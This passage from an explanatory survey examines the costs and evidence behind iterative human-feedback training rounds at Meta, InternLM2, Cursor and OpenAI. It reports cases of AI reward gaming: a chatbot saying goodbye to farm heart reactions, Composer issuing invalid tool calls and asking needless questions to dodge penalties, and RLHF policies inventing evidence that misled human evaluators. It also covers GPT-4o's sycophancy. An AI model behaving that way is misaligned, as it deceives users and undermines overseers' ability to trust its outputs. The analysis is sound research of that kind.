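Human raters found the 70-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT more evenly matched than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 prompts, the model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, or won about 53% with ties excluded. GPT-4 judged different prompts, so the gap doesn't directly measure its error, but it is a reason not to read the scores that models gave each version as human win rates.

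The *Llama 2* report also has one human measure that covers several updates, taken from red-teaming exercises in which people try to make a model give unsafe answers. Over these exercises, the number of successful prompts against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Other safety training contributed to the fall, so Meta can't credit all of it to preference rounds, but a rate per hour of human effort is easy to compare with a budget.

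### Better models make labels less informative

As a policy improves, its responses become harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of held-out choices between responses from the early model, 70% between responses from best-of-n sampling, and 67% between responses from the weekly policies.

Llama 2's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred a response. Over the 14 batches, "significantly better" ratings became less common, and "negligibly better" or "unsure" ratings became much more common. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices rated "significantly better" but 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure", which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Developers pay for both kinds of label, but the reward model learns very little from the second kind.

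Meta responded to this problem in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with harder prompts after each one to find the model's remaining weaknesses. Annotators again rated how strongly they preferred one response to another, and Meta trained only on comparisons with the two strongest of the four ratings. It used these comparisons from every round to train the reward model, but mainly the latest batches for DPO.

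Annotators could also improve the response they had chosen by editing it or by asking the model to revise it based on their feedback. The edited response was then ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Editing takes longer than choosing, but it can produce useful training data when both original responses are good, because the edited version may be better than anything the policy wrote.

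Meta reports that about 82% of the comparisons covered general English and 7% covered coding, but not the total number. It also gives no human win rate for each round over the previous one and doesn't measure what the edits added. These figures can't establish whether each of the six rounds was worthwhile.

### Lost skills and targeted patches

A round can improve a model on average and still damage a particular skill. Meta trained each version of Llama 2, up to the third, only on responses sampled from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. It says this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but it gives no figures. Staff found the problem by reading poems, so a developer that looks only at average reward could easily miss a similar loss.

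Developers can sometimes fix a fault in the reward model with very few labels. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes three rounds of PPO for a family of chat models. After each round, the developers looked for ways the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, then paired responses from early and late in that round's training to show each exploit clearly. For each exploit, 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from favouring it.

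Hahm and colleagues used ordinary comparisons and needed several rounds to curb an unwanted word. Each InternLM2 pair was made to contrast a response that had the fault with one that didn't, which probably explains why so few pairs were enough. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the InternLM2 report doesn't measure how often a patch worked.

To improve the model generally, the InternLM2 team asked professional annotators to compare responses from models at several stages of training. Labeling took so long that each round began with whatever labels had already arrived, which might not include any for the current models' responses. The reward model's training set reached 2.4 million pairs, but the InternLM2 report doesn't give the share labeled by humans or the gain from each round.

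### Human judgments since 2025

The leading laboratories do not publish how many human rounds they now run, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for model training come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects. Many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human preferences.

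The shift toward model-generated data had begun before 2025. Most of Llama 3's post-training data came from models. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of its multilingual fine-tuning data, and Meta considered it impractical to have people annotate very long documents. For programming, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta addressed this by running the generated programs and their tests, so that the model could learn from its errors.

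Many developers now use rubrics to judge qualities that a program can't check, such as the clarity of an explanation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria, such as accuracy, tone and presentation, for a particular prompt. In its method, one model writes the rubric and another uses it to judge two responses. Both learn from a dataset of comparisons, so the method still needs preference labels.

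Rubrics that people write in advance can be too general. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested how well rubrics predict which of two research reports people prefer. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question did much better. The most accurate came from a model trained mainly to match human preferences, with an AI judge's assessment of the rubric as a secondary reward.

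A model can also write a misleading rubric. *C2* (2026) trains a verifier to decide whether each rubric is helpful before relying on it. If the verifier marks a rubric as misleading, it judges the responses again without it.

People increasingly write the scoring criteria and check the results. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics. A model scored most of the responses, while fixed rules scored those with checkable answers, such as the length of a prison sentence. An annotator then checked each resulting preference, and the benchmark includes only the pairs on which the annotator agreed with the automatic choice. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the cases in which a person would have corrected the model, which may be the most useful ones in a hybrid pipeline.

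Lambert adds that developers now also have people write prompts and difficult tasks. A lab could therefore spend more on human work while collecting fewer comparisons.

### The cost of a round

The total cost of a round has three parts:

$$\text{cost} = n\,p + T + D\,w$$

where n is the number of labels, p the price of each, T the cost of training and evaluation, D the number of days the project waits, and w the cost of each day's delay.

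Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *TS-Align* that human annotators cost $0.30 per comparison and take about 37 seconds for each one (0.027 comparisons per second). They took these figures from AlpacaEval, a 2023 project on judging answers to mostly short instructions. At these rates, 20,000 comparisons cost $6,000 and take about 206 hours of annotators' time.

Experts cost more and usually take longer. The hourly rates and times in the table's two expert rows are illustrative, since actual prices vary by field and contract.

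| Annotators | Price per label | 20,000 labels | 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 figures, 37 seconds each | $0.30 | $6,000, 206 hours | $60,000, 2,058 hours |
| Experts at $60 an hour, 10 minutes each | $10 | $200,000, 3,333 hours | $2 million, 33,333 hours |
| Experts at $150 an hour, 20 minutes each | $50 | $1 million, 6,667 hours | $10 million, 66,667 hours |

Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000 for six weeks of data, which is the only recent market price here. That would buy 50,000 labels at $10 each or 10,000 at $50. At $0.30 each, it would buy 1.7 million, more than Meta collected for Llama 2, so teams that sign such contracts are almost certainly paying much more than $0.30 per label.

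$0.30 per comparison is probably too low, even for ordinary chat. The two responses in an average Llama 2 comparison totaled about 470 tokens, or roughly 350 words. Reading them takes about a minute and a half at 240 words a minute, and the annotators also had to write the prompt. The Llama 2 comparisons would have cost about $425,000 at $0.30 each, but the real bill was probably several times that.

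A more efficient algorithm also saves more money when each label costs more. If the tenfold saving in DeepMind's simulation held with human annotators, needing 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 would save $54,000 at the 2023 price and $1.8 million at $10 per label.

#### Training

Training a small model costs much less than the labels. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy in about 9 hours on eight processors, which would cost about $150 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

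For large models, training can cost more than cheap labels. Each PPO step for the largest Llama 2 model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted 18 to 37 hours. If it used 500 processors at the same assumed price, one run would cost $18,000 to $37,000. That is several times the price of 20,000 labels at $0.30 each, but less than a fifth of their price at $10 each. Developers also train several candidates in each round, and each one adds to the cost.

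#### Waiting

Twenty annotators could do 206 hours of labelling in less than two working days. In practice, a round takes longer because the annotators need instructions and developers need to check the results. At 10 minutes per label, 20,000 labels would take the same 20 annotators more than four weeks of full-time work.

Lambert describes other delays. Data companies plan their workforces weeks ahead, particularly for mathematics and coding, so a team can't always postpone a batch until its model is ready. Teams throw away more of the data from the early weeks of a contract, which are partly for calibration. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the training pipeline isn't ready by then, they may have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models they no longer trust.

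If a team discards a third of its labels, each usable label costs 50% more. Lambert says millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a final model.

#### The price of an AI judge

Zhang and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.00046 per comparison and 0.55 comparisons per second. At those rates, it could label 20,000 pairs in about 10 hours for $9. The model is now old, but the more than 600-fold difference in price between it and paid annotators explains why developers moved routine comparisons to AI judges.

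Cheap judgments from models also make it easy to measure each round. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a small reward model picked two of the policy's responses to each of 30,000 prompts, and a larger reward model decided which was better. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the average win rate over the starting model was 65.7% after one round and 69.7% after two. A single run of DPO on 40,000 existing human comparisons reached 60.4%.

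However, most or all of those human comparisons covered other models' responses, while the AI judgments covered the current policy's own. The experiment therefore supports judging current responses, but it can't separate that benefit from the effect of using AI rather than human judges. At the 2023 price, 40,000 human comparisons of the policy's own responses would have cost $12,000.

### When another round stops paying

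Another round is worthwhile if the improvement is worth more than the labels, training and delay, and if spending the same money elsewhere wouldn't achieve more. Suppose each round costs $250,000, including 20,000 labels at $10 each, and people prefer the new policy to the previous one by the following margins.

| Round | Win rate over the previous policy | Cost per point above 50% |
|---|---|---|
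| 1 | 60% | $25,000 |
| 2 | 55% | $50,000 |
| 3 | 52% | $125,000 |

If the team could gain a point for $60,000 by improving its prompts or its starting model, it should stop after the second round. These win rates are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since gains levelled off after about three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. Three is not a general limit, though, because those rounds kept drawing on the same kind of prompts, while Meta made its prompts harder after each of Llama 3's six rounds.

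The cost per point can also rise because fewer labels are useful in later rounds. If labels cost $10 each and the share of pairs with a clear preference falls from 60% to 30%, the cost per clear preference rises from about $17 to $33. Harder prompts can raise that share again. A small set of targeted pairs, like InternLM2's, may also be a better purchase at that stage than another large batch.

Measuring a small gain is expensive too. Telling a 52% win rate from an even result takes about 2,400 comparisons, which cost $720 at the 2023 price or $24,000 at $10 each. Meta avoided most of this cost by having the new and previous models both write responses for the next batch, so it could use the same labels to train the reward model and compare the two versions. With this method, the team learns whether the last round was worth its cost only after it has begun paying for another batch, and it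 still has to estimate whether the next round will be worthwhile.

Comparing the cost of these rounds with their gain requires the number of labels in each round, their price, and the new policy's win rate over the previous one, as judged by humans on the same prompts. None of the main published reports gives all three.

| Pipeline | Rounds | Labels | Gain judged by people | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
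| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | One run, with the reward model fitted 20 times | 60,000 per task | 64–65% against offline labelling | Repeated runs |
| Anthropic, 2022 | About five weekly updates | 22,000, after 96,000 earlier ones | Mixed data clearly beat early data at equal size | Gain from each update |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Five versions, 14 batches | 1,418,091 | Roughly level with ChatGPT at the end | Each version against the last |
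| InternLM2, 2024 | Three | Up to 2.4 million pairs, human share not given | None by round | Gain from each round |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Six | Only shares by topic | None by round | Number of labels and gain from each round |

Dong and colleagues note that the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results are not fully available, so outsiders can't rerun the rounds to fill these gaps. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds, starting with 55,000 recorded attempts, in which people asked an agent to build towers. It concludes that researchers still need to learn how performance depends on the amount of data and how best to alternate training with human feedback.

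Even a complete set of win rates would not show whether new labels improved the policy, because developers usually also change the prompts, training settings and annotators between rounds. A laboratory can separate these effects by training two policies with the same settings, one on all its comparisons and one without the latest batch, and having people compare their outputs. The difference in quality is the effect of the latest batch, and measuring it takes one additional reward model, one additional policy and a few thousand judgments.

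## Rounds driven by users of deployed products

Users of a deployed product react to the model's responses for free. They accept or delete suggested code, press a heart or a thumbs-up, keep chatting or leave, and complain when an answer is wrong. Because they are reacting to the current model, developers who train on these reactions soon after collecting them get on-policy data without hiring annotators. Meta has described two such systems, and so has Cursor, a coding tool that became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Both companies are reporting on their own products, and they often give percentage changes without the underlying numbers.

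### From a reaction to a training signal

Developers have to turn each kind of reaction into a number or a training example, and each conversion can introduce different kinds of errors.

| What the user does | Training signal | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or keeps suggested code | A positive reward, with a negative one for rejected code | The code contains a bug the user hasn't noticed |
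| Presses a heart or thumbs-up | A classifier learns to predict the reaction, and its prediction becomes a score | Most people who like a response press nothing |
| Continues the conversation | A classifier learns to predict whether the user will reply soon | The user is replying only to correct an error |
| Complains | A negative reward, or text that guides a correction | The complaint is vague or concerns an earlier answer |

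Complaints contain the most information, and methods such as RLHI and the self-distillation of Kleine Buening and colleagues use the wording of those complaints. But this doesn't always help. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained on feedback from two collections of chat logs. Using the content of users' messages in addition to whether they were positive or negative improved results on the short questions in MT-Bench, but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

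Silence is the main problem with buttons. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a recorded reaction requires two things, that the user liked the response and that the user bothered to react:

$$P(\text{reaction}) = P(\text{likes it}) \times P(\text{reacts, given that they like it})$$

If people like 60% of responses and react to one in 600 of those, only 0.1% of responses get a reaction, and people liked about 60% of the rest too. A classifier that treats silence as dislike therefore learns from labels that are wrong about 60% of the time. How often people react to responses they like also varies by topic. If they react to one in 100 of the friendly chats they like but one in 1,000 of the spreadsheet answers they like, the classifier will score friendly chat far higher, even if people like both equally often.

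### Training on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI chatbot using the heart reactions that users give messages. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlate with users returning. New users whose share of first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep users, since people who already like chatbots may both press hearts and return.

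Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million responses, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier to predict which ones had them. Unlike annotators' comparisons, these labels each apply to a single response, and the prompts are unrelated. To test how much this matters, the researchers took existing comparisons from Anthropic, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. Labelling single responses instead of comparing pairs therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, although every label in this test came from an annotator, so the test didn't include errors from users who like a response but don't give it a heart.

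The heart classifier was very good at predicting changes in how often users gave hearts. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta measured in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare what they do. Meta had not optimised any of those versions for hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3 70B on a reward that combined a helpfulness model, a safety model and the heart classifier. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7 and the safety model 0.3, while the weight on the heart classifier varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

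| Weight on hearts | Messages with a heart | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 messages. The lower weight raised it by 9.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. Helpfulness and safety both got somewhat worse on Han and colleagues' own measures, although they describe both as maintained.

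The last column shows how the policy exploited the classifier. People tend to press a heart as a conversation ends, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example with the lower weight, the chatbot said goodbye in reply to a greeting. With the highest weight, it kept saying goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

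The classifier also gave low scores to appropriate refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which might allow a goodbye at the end of a chat but not in the middle of one.

### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

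In Meta's second system, user reactions influence the policy less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven internally, launched the product in July 2024, and released eight more versions by the following spring. Each cycle had six steps.

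1. Meta collects conversations with the current model, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening turns.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses for how engaging they are and rewrite poor ones. Some work from saved conversations, while others chat with the characters themselves.
3. The comparisons so far train new preference models, which are reward models in the usual sense. Separate classifiers learn to predict what users do, such as replying within ten minutes or pressing thumbs-up.
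4. Candidate models write several responses to recent user prompts, and the best-scoring ones become fine-tuning examples.
5. Meta fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on these examples and other data, applies DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and then runs reinforcement learning against a preference model.
6. The new model goes through automatic checks and a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

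Pooling the comparisons and starting from the same base model are also the choices that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

The preference models supply the main reward because Meta found the user classifiers too easy to exploit. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question that came before it, so the classifier scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model is saying something flattering. Training on that habit encourages the kind of sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by topic, for instance between romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier can score the topic instead of the response. Its score can also reflect the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Meta ended up using only two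 of the classifiers, for continued conversation and thumbs-up, and only as extra scores when ranking candidates in step 4.

#### Why each round needed fresh data

Nie and colleagues provide some of the best evidence from human annotators that old feedback goes out of date. A preference model trained on comparisons up to November 2024 predicted 61.9% of annotators' choices on saved conversations in the December batch. Training on that batch too raised its accuracy to 74.2%. On live chats with annotators, accuracy rose from 54.6%, little better than guessing, to 66.9%. Accuracy on earlier batches hardly changed.

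Another test varied the age of the prompts. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. Depth is the amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged, and breadth is the average share of test days on which a user engaged. Most experiments on fresh data rely on a simulated annotator, but this one measured the behavior of real users.

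#### What the rounds achieved

Before launch, annotators compared each version with the one before it, and the new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Chained together with the Bradley-Terry formula, these results imply that version 7 would beat version 2 about 56% of the time. Over the same period, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% to 46.2%. The reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't include such human win rates for each round. But Nie and colleagues don't give the number of labels, so the labeling cost of each gain is unknown.

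Accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in version 8. Nearly all of this improvement came before the public launch, so it was mainly due to annotators and internal testers. The IFEval gain was also partly a recovery, since the ordinary Llama 3 70B chat model scores 87.5%.

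The next table gives the A/B results after launch, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often the preference model favoured the new version over the previous one, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user prompts | Preferred, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
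| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. By their own figures, only six did, because breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. Some gains also came from new features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as the release's entire gain in breadth. Version 10 let characters send images without being asked.

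#### The version that failed

Version 12 had the highest preference score of any release on user prompts, yet people who used it engaged less. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation, in which the policy adapted to the user prompts in training without improving more generally. Its drop to 43.7% on internal prompts was a warning sign of this problem.

Meta responded with a rule that the preference model should favour a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, but they report 68.1% on user prompts for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two kinds of prompt distinguishes the failure more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other. With only one failure, either measure could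 match it by coincidence.

### Does engagement measure alignment?

The A/B tests show that people used most new versions more, but people may return to a chatbot because it is enjoyable or useful, because it flatters them, or because it takes the place of company they would be better off having. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of companion chatbots over time, found that heavier use at the start predicted heavier use later, which was associated with lower well-being. The indirect associations were small, between −0.02 and −0.03. The analysis accounted for well-being at the start, but other changes in people's lives could still explain the pattern, and the study does not evaluate Meta's characters.

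Meta's two systems also show that engagement signals can conflict. Training on hearts encouraged the chatbot to end conversations, while a reward for continued conversation encourages a model to prolong them. Neither signal indicates when a particular conversation ought to end, since a user may stop after finding an answer or after giving up.

Engagement is easier to defend as a check on a reward model than as a definition of alignment. In version 12, it revealed a fault that the preference score on user prompts had hidden, but it can't reveal a fault that people enjoy. Meta also tracked unnecessary refusals, preachy answers and failures to follow instructions, which cover more of what makes a response good, but its published measures don't include users' well-being.

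### Cursor's shorter loop

Programming offers signals closer to what the user wants, because people usually try to use the code. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes training the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

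The reward has to teach the model when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. A policy that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion when it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the edit and for suggestions elsewhere in the code.

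Training uses a policy gradient, the same kind of update as COACH's, with the reward in place of a trainer's reaction. The gradient estimate is valid only for suggestions sampled from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can calculate the next. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

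In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs automatic tests for regressions, and releases the new checkpoint to users if the tests go well. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't report baseline values or margins of error.

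Composer needed extensive training before users' reactions could improve it. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the base model's pretraining and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, explains that people won't use a bad model, so it would receive no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure, adds that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task and compare them, while a real user provides the outcome of only one. A bad attempt in the product also wastes the user's time, rather than just some computing time. Real-time training therefore follows simulated training, as the human rounds follow reward-model training in a hybrid pipeline.

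#### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Because training made failed attempts less likely but didn't penalize invalid calls, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as negative examples.

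The second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

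Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite fault and discouraged clarifying questions. In both cases, the reward scored questions incorrectly because their value becomes clear only later in the conversation.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when users are trying to finish real work than in a simulator, where cheating earns the model a higher score. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which users notice immediately, but less convincing for code that works at first and fails a month later.

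### Five hours or a month

Meta released its eight post-launch versions about 31 days apart on average, a period in which Cursor, at its fastest, could release roughly 150 Composer checkpoints. Cursor's short loop keeps the data close to on-policy and can expose a loophole within days. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh user reactions are noisy enough to require large batches, and that older data would raise the risk of overoptimisation.

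Ziegler and colleagues gave up continuous labelling in 2019 partly because training had to pause for annotators. Cursor's users supply reactions as they use the product, but Cassano says many processors still sit idle while each batch of fresh data arrives.

Meta's slower cycle gives annotators time to compare responses and staff time to investigate faults, and it allows a week-long test that can measure whether people return. A five-hour cycle can train only on consequences that appear within hours. Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects that as agents work alone for longer, feedback will become rarer and will concern a finished result. Cassano therefore expects the loop to lengthen again.

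### What free feedback costs

User reactions bring the label price in a round's cost formula close to zero, but the other costs remain. Meta's heart dataset contained 100,000 hearts, which took about 100 million responses to collect at one heart per 1,000 messages. Only a very large product can supply that many responses. Buying 100,000 comparisons instead would cost $30,000 at the 2023 price of $0.30 each, or $1 million at $10 each. Free reactions therefore save the most when the alternative is expert labour, but this may be the work ordinary users are least able to do.

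Training and testing still cost money. One run of Han and colleagues' method used 256 processors for one or two days, or about $12,000 to $25,000 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Rare reactions also require larger tests. An A/B test needs about 1.6 million prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative rise from a heart-reaction rate of 0.1%. Detecting the same relative change in an acceptance rate near 25%, like the threshold in the Tab example, would take only a few thousand suggestions.

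Developers can choose which prompts paid annotators judge, show them two responses, and give them time to check facts, but developers have little control over which users react. Heavy users supply more data than occasional ones, and heart reactions come disproportionately from emotional conversations. Users also react only to what they notice. Someone who asks when the Titanic sank probably doesn't know the date, and may thank the model for a wrong answer.

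Users are better placed than annotators to reveal faults that developers didn't think to look for. Meta found in its traffic that the characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. It built training examples from those failures. The preference model also favoured English, so Meta collected extra comparisons from paid annotators to help correct it. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

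## How human feedback can reinforce a model's errors

A hybrid pipeline relies on people to correct the reward model's errors. This works only if people notice the errors and rate those answers lower, and if retraining updates the reward model to reflect their judgments. People may approve a wrong answer because it looks right or because it pleases them. Even when their judgments are accurate, the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next, and new errors can appear as fast as old ones disappear.

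### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the results. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another policy of the same size wrote Python solutions to difficult problems.

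Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged responses from both the starting model and the trained policy to 250 questions in each task, without knowing which model had written them.

The policies trained on three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and another from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, a solution earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because the students also relied on a few simple tests.

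| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained policies' responses, but the responses were barely more correct. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers. In one reading setup, people's judgments ended up worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes for both models and students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

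The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the starting model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so students had to depend on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find.

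Another round of training on these judgments would have rewarded nearly half of the wrong programs and most of the wrong reading answers. Wen and colleagues did not run that round, so their experiment shows that the labels were bad but not how much they would have harmed the model.

The training setup probably exaggerated the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

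Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or the prompting also mattered.

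The version of the critique posted on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, shortening affected about a third of the prompts, so it is less likely to account for the whole result there.

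These policies did mislead people, but the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does. They are more relevant to work that neither the reward model nor the annotator can check properly, such as a long research report whose sources nobody has time to read.

### Errors people like

People also reward some faults that are easy to see. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The update also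 changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed.

The same kind of feedback made the sycophancy harder to catch, because an A/B test that measures approval is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to seek it. Users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' reactions.

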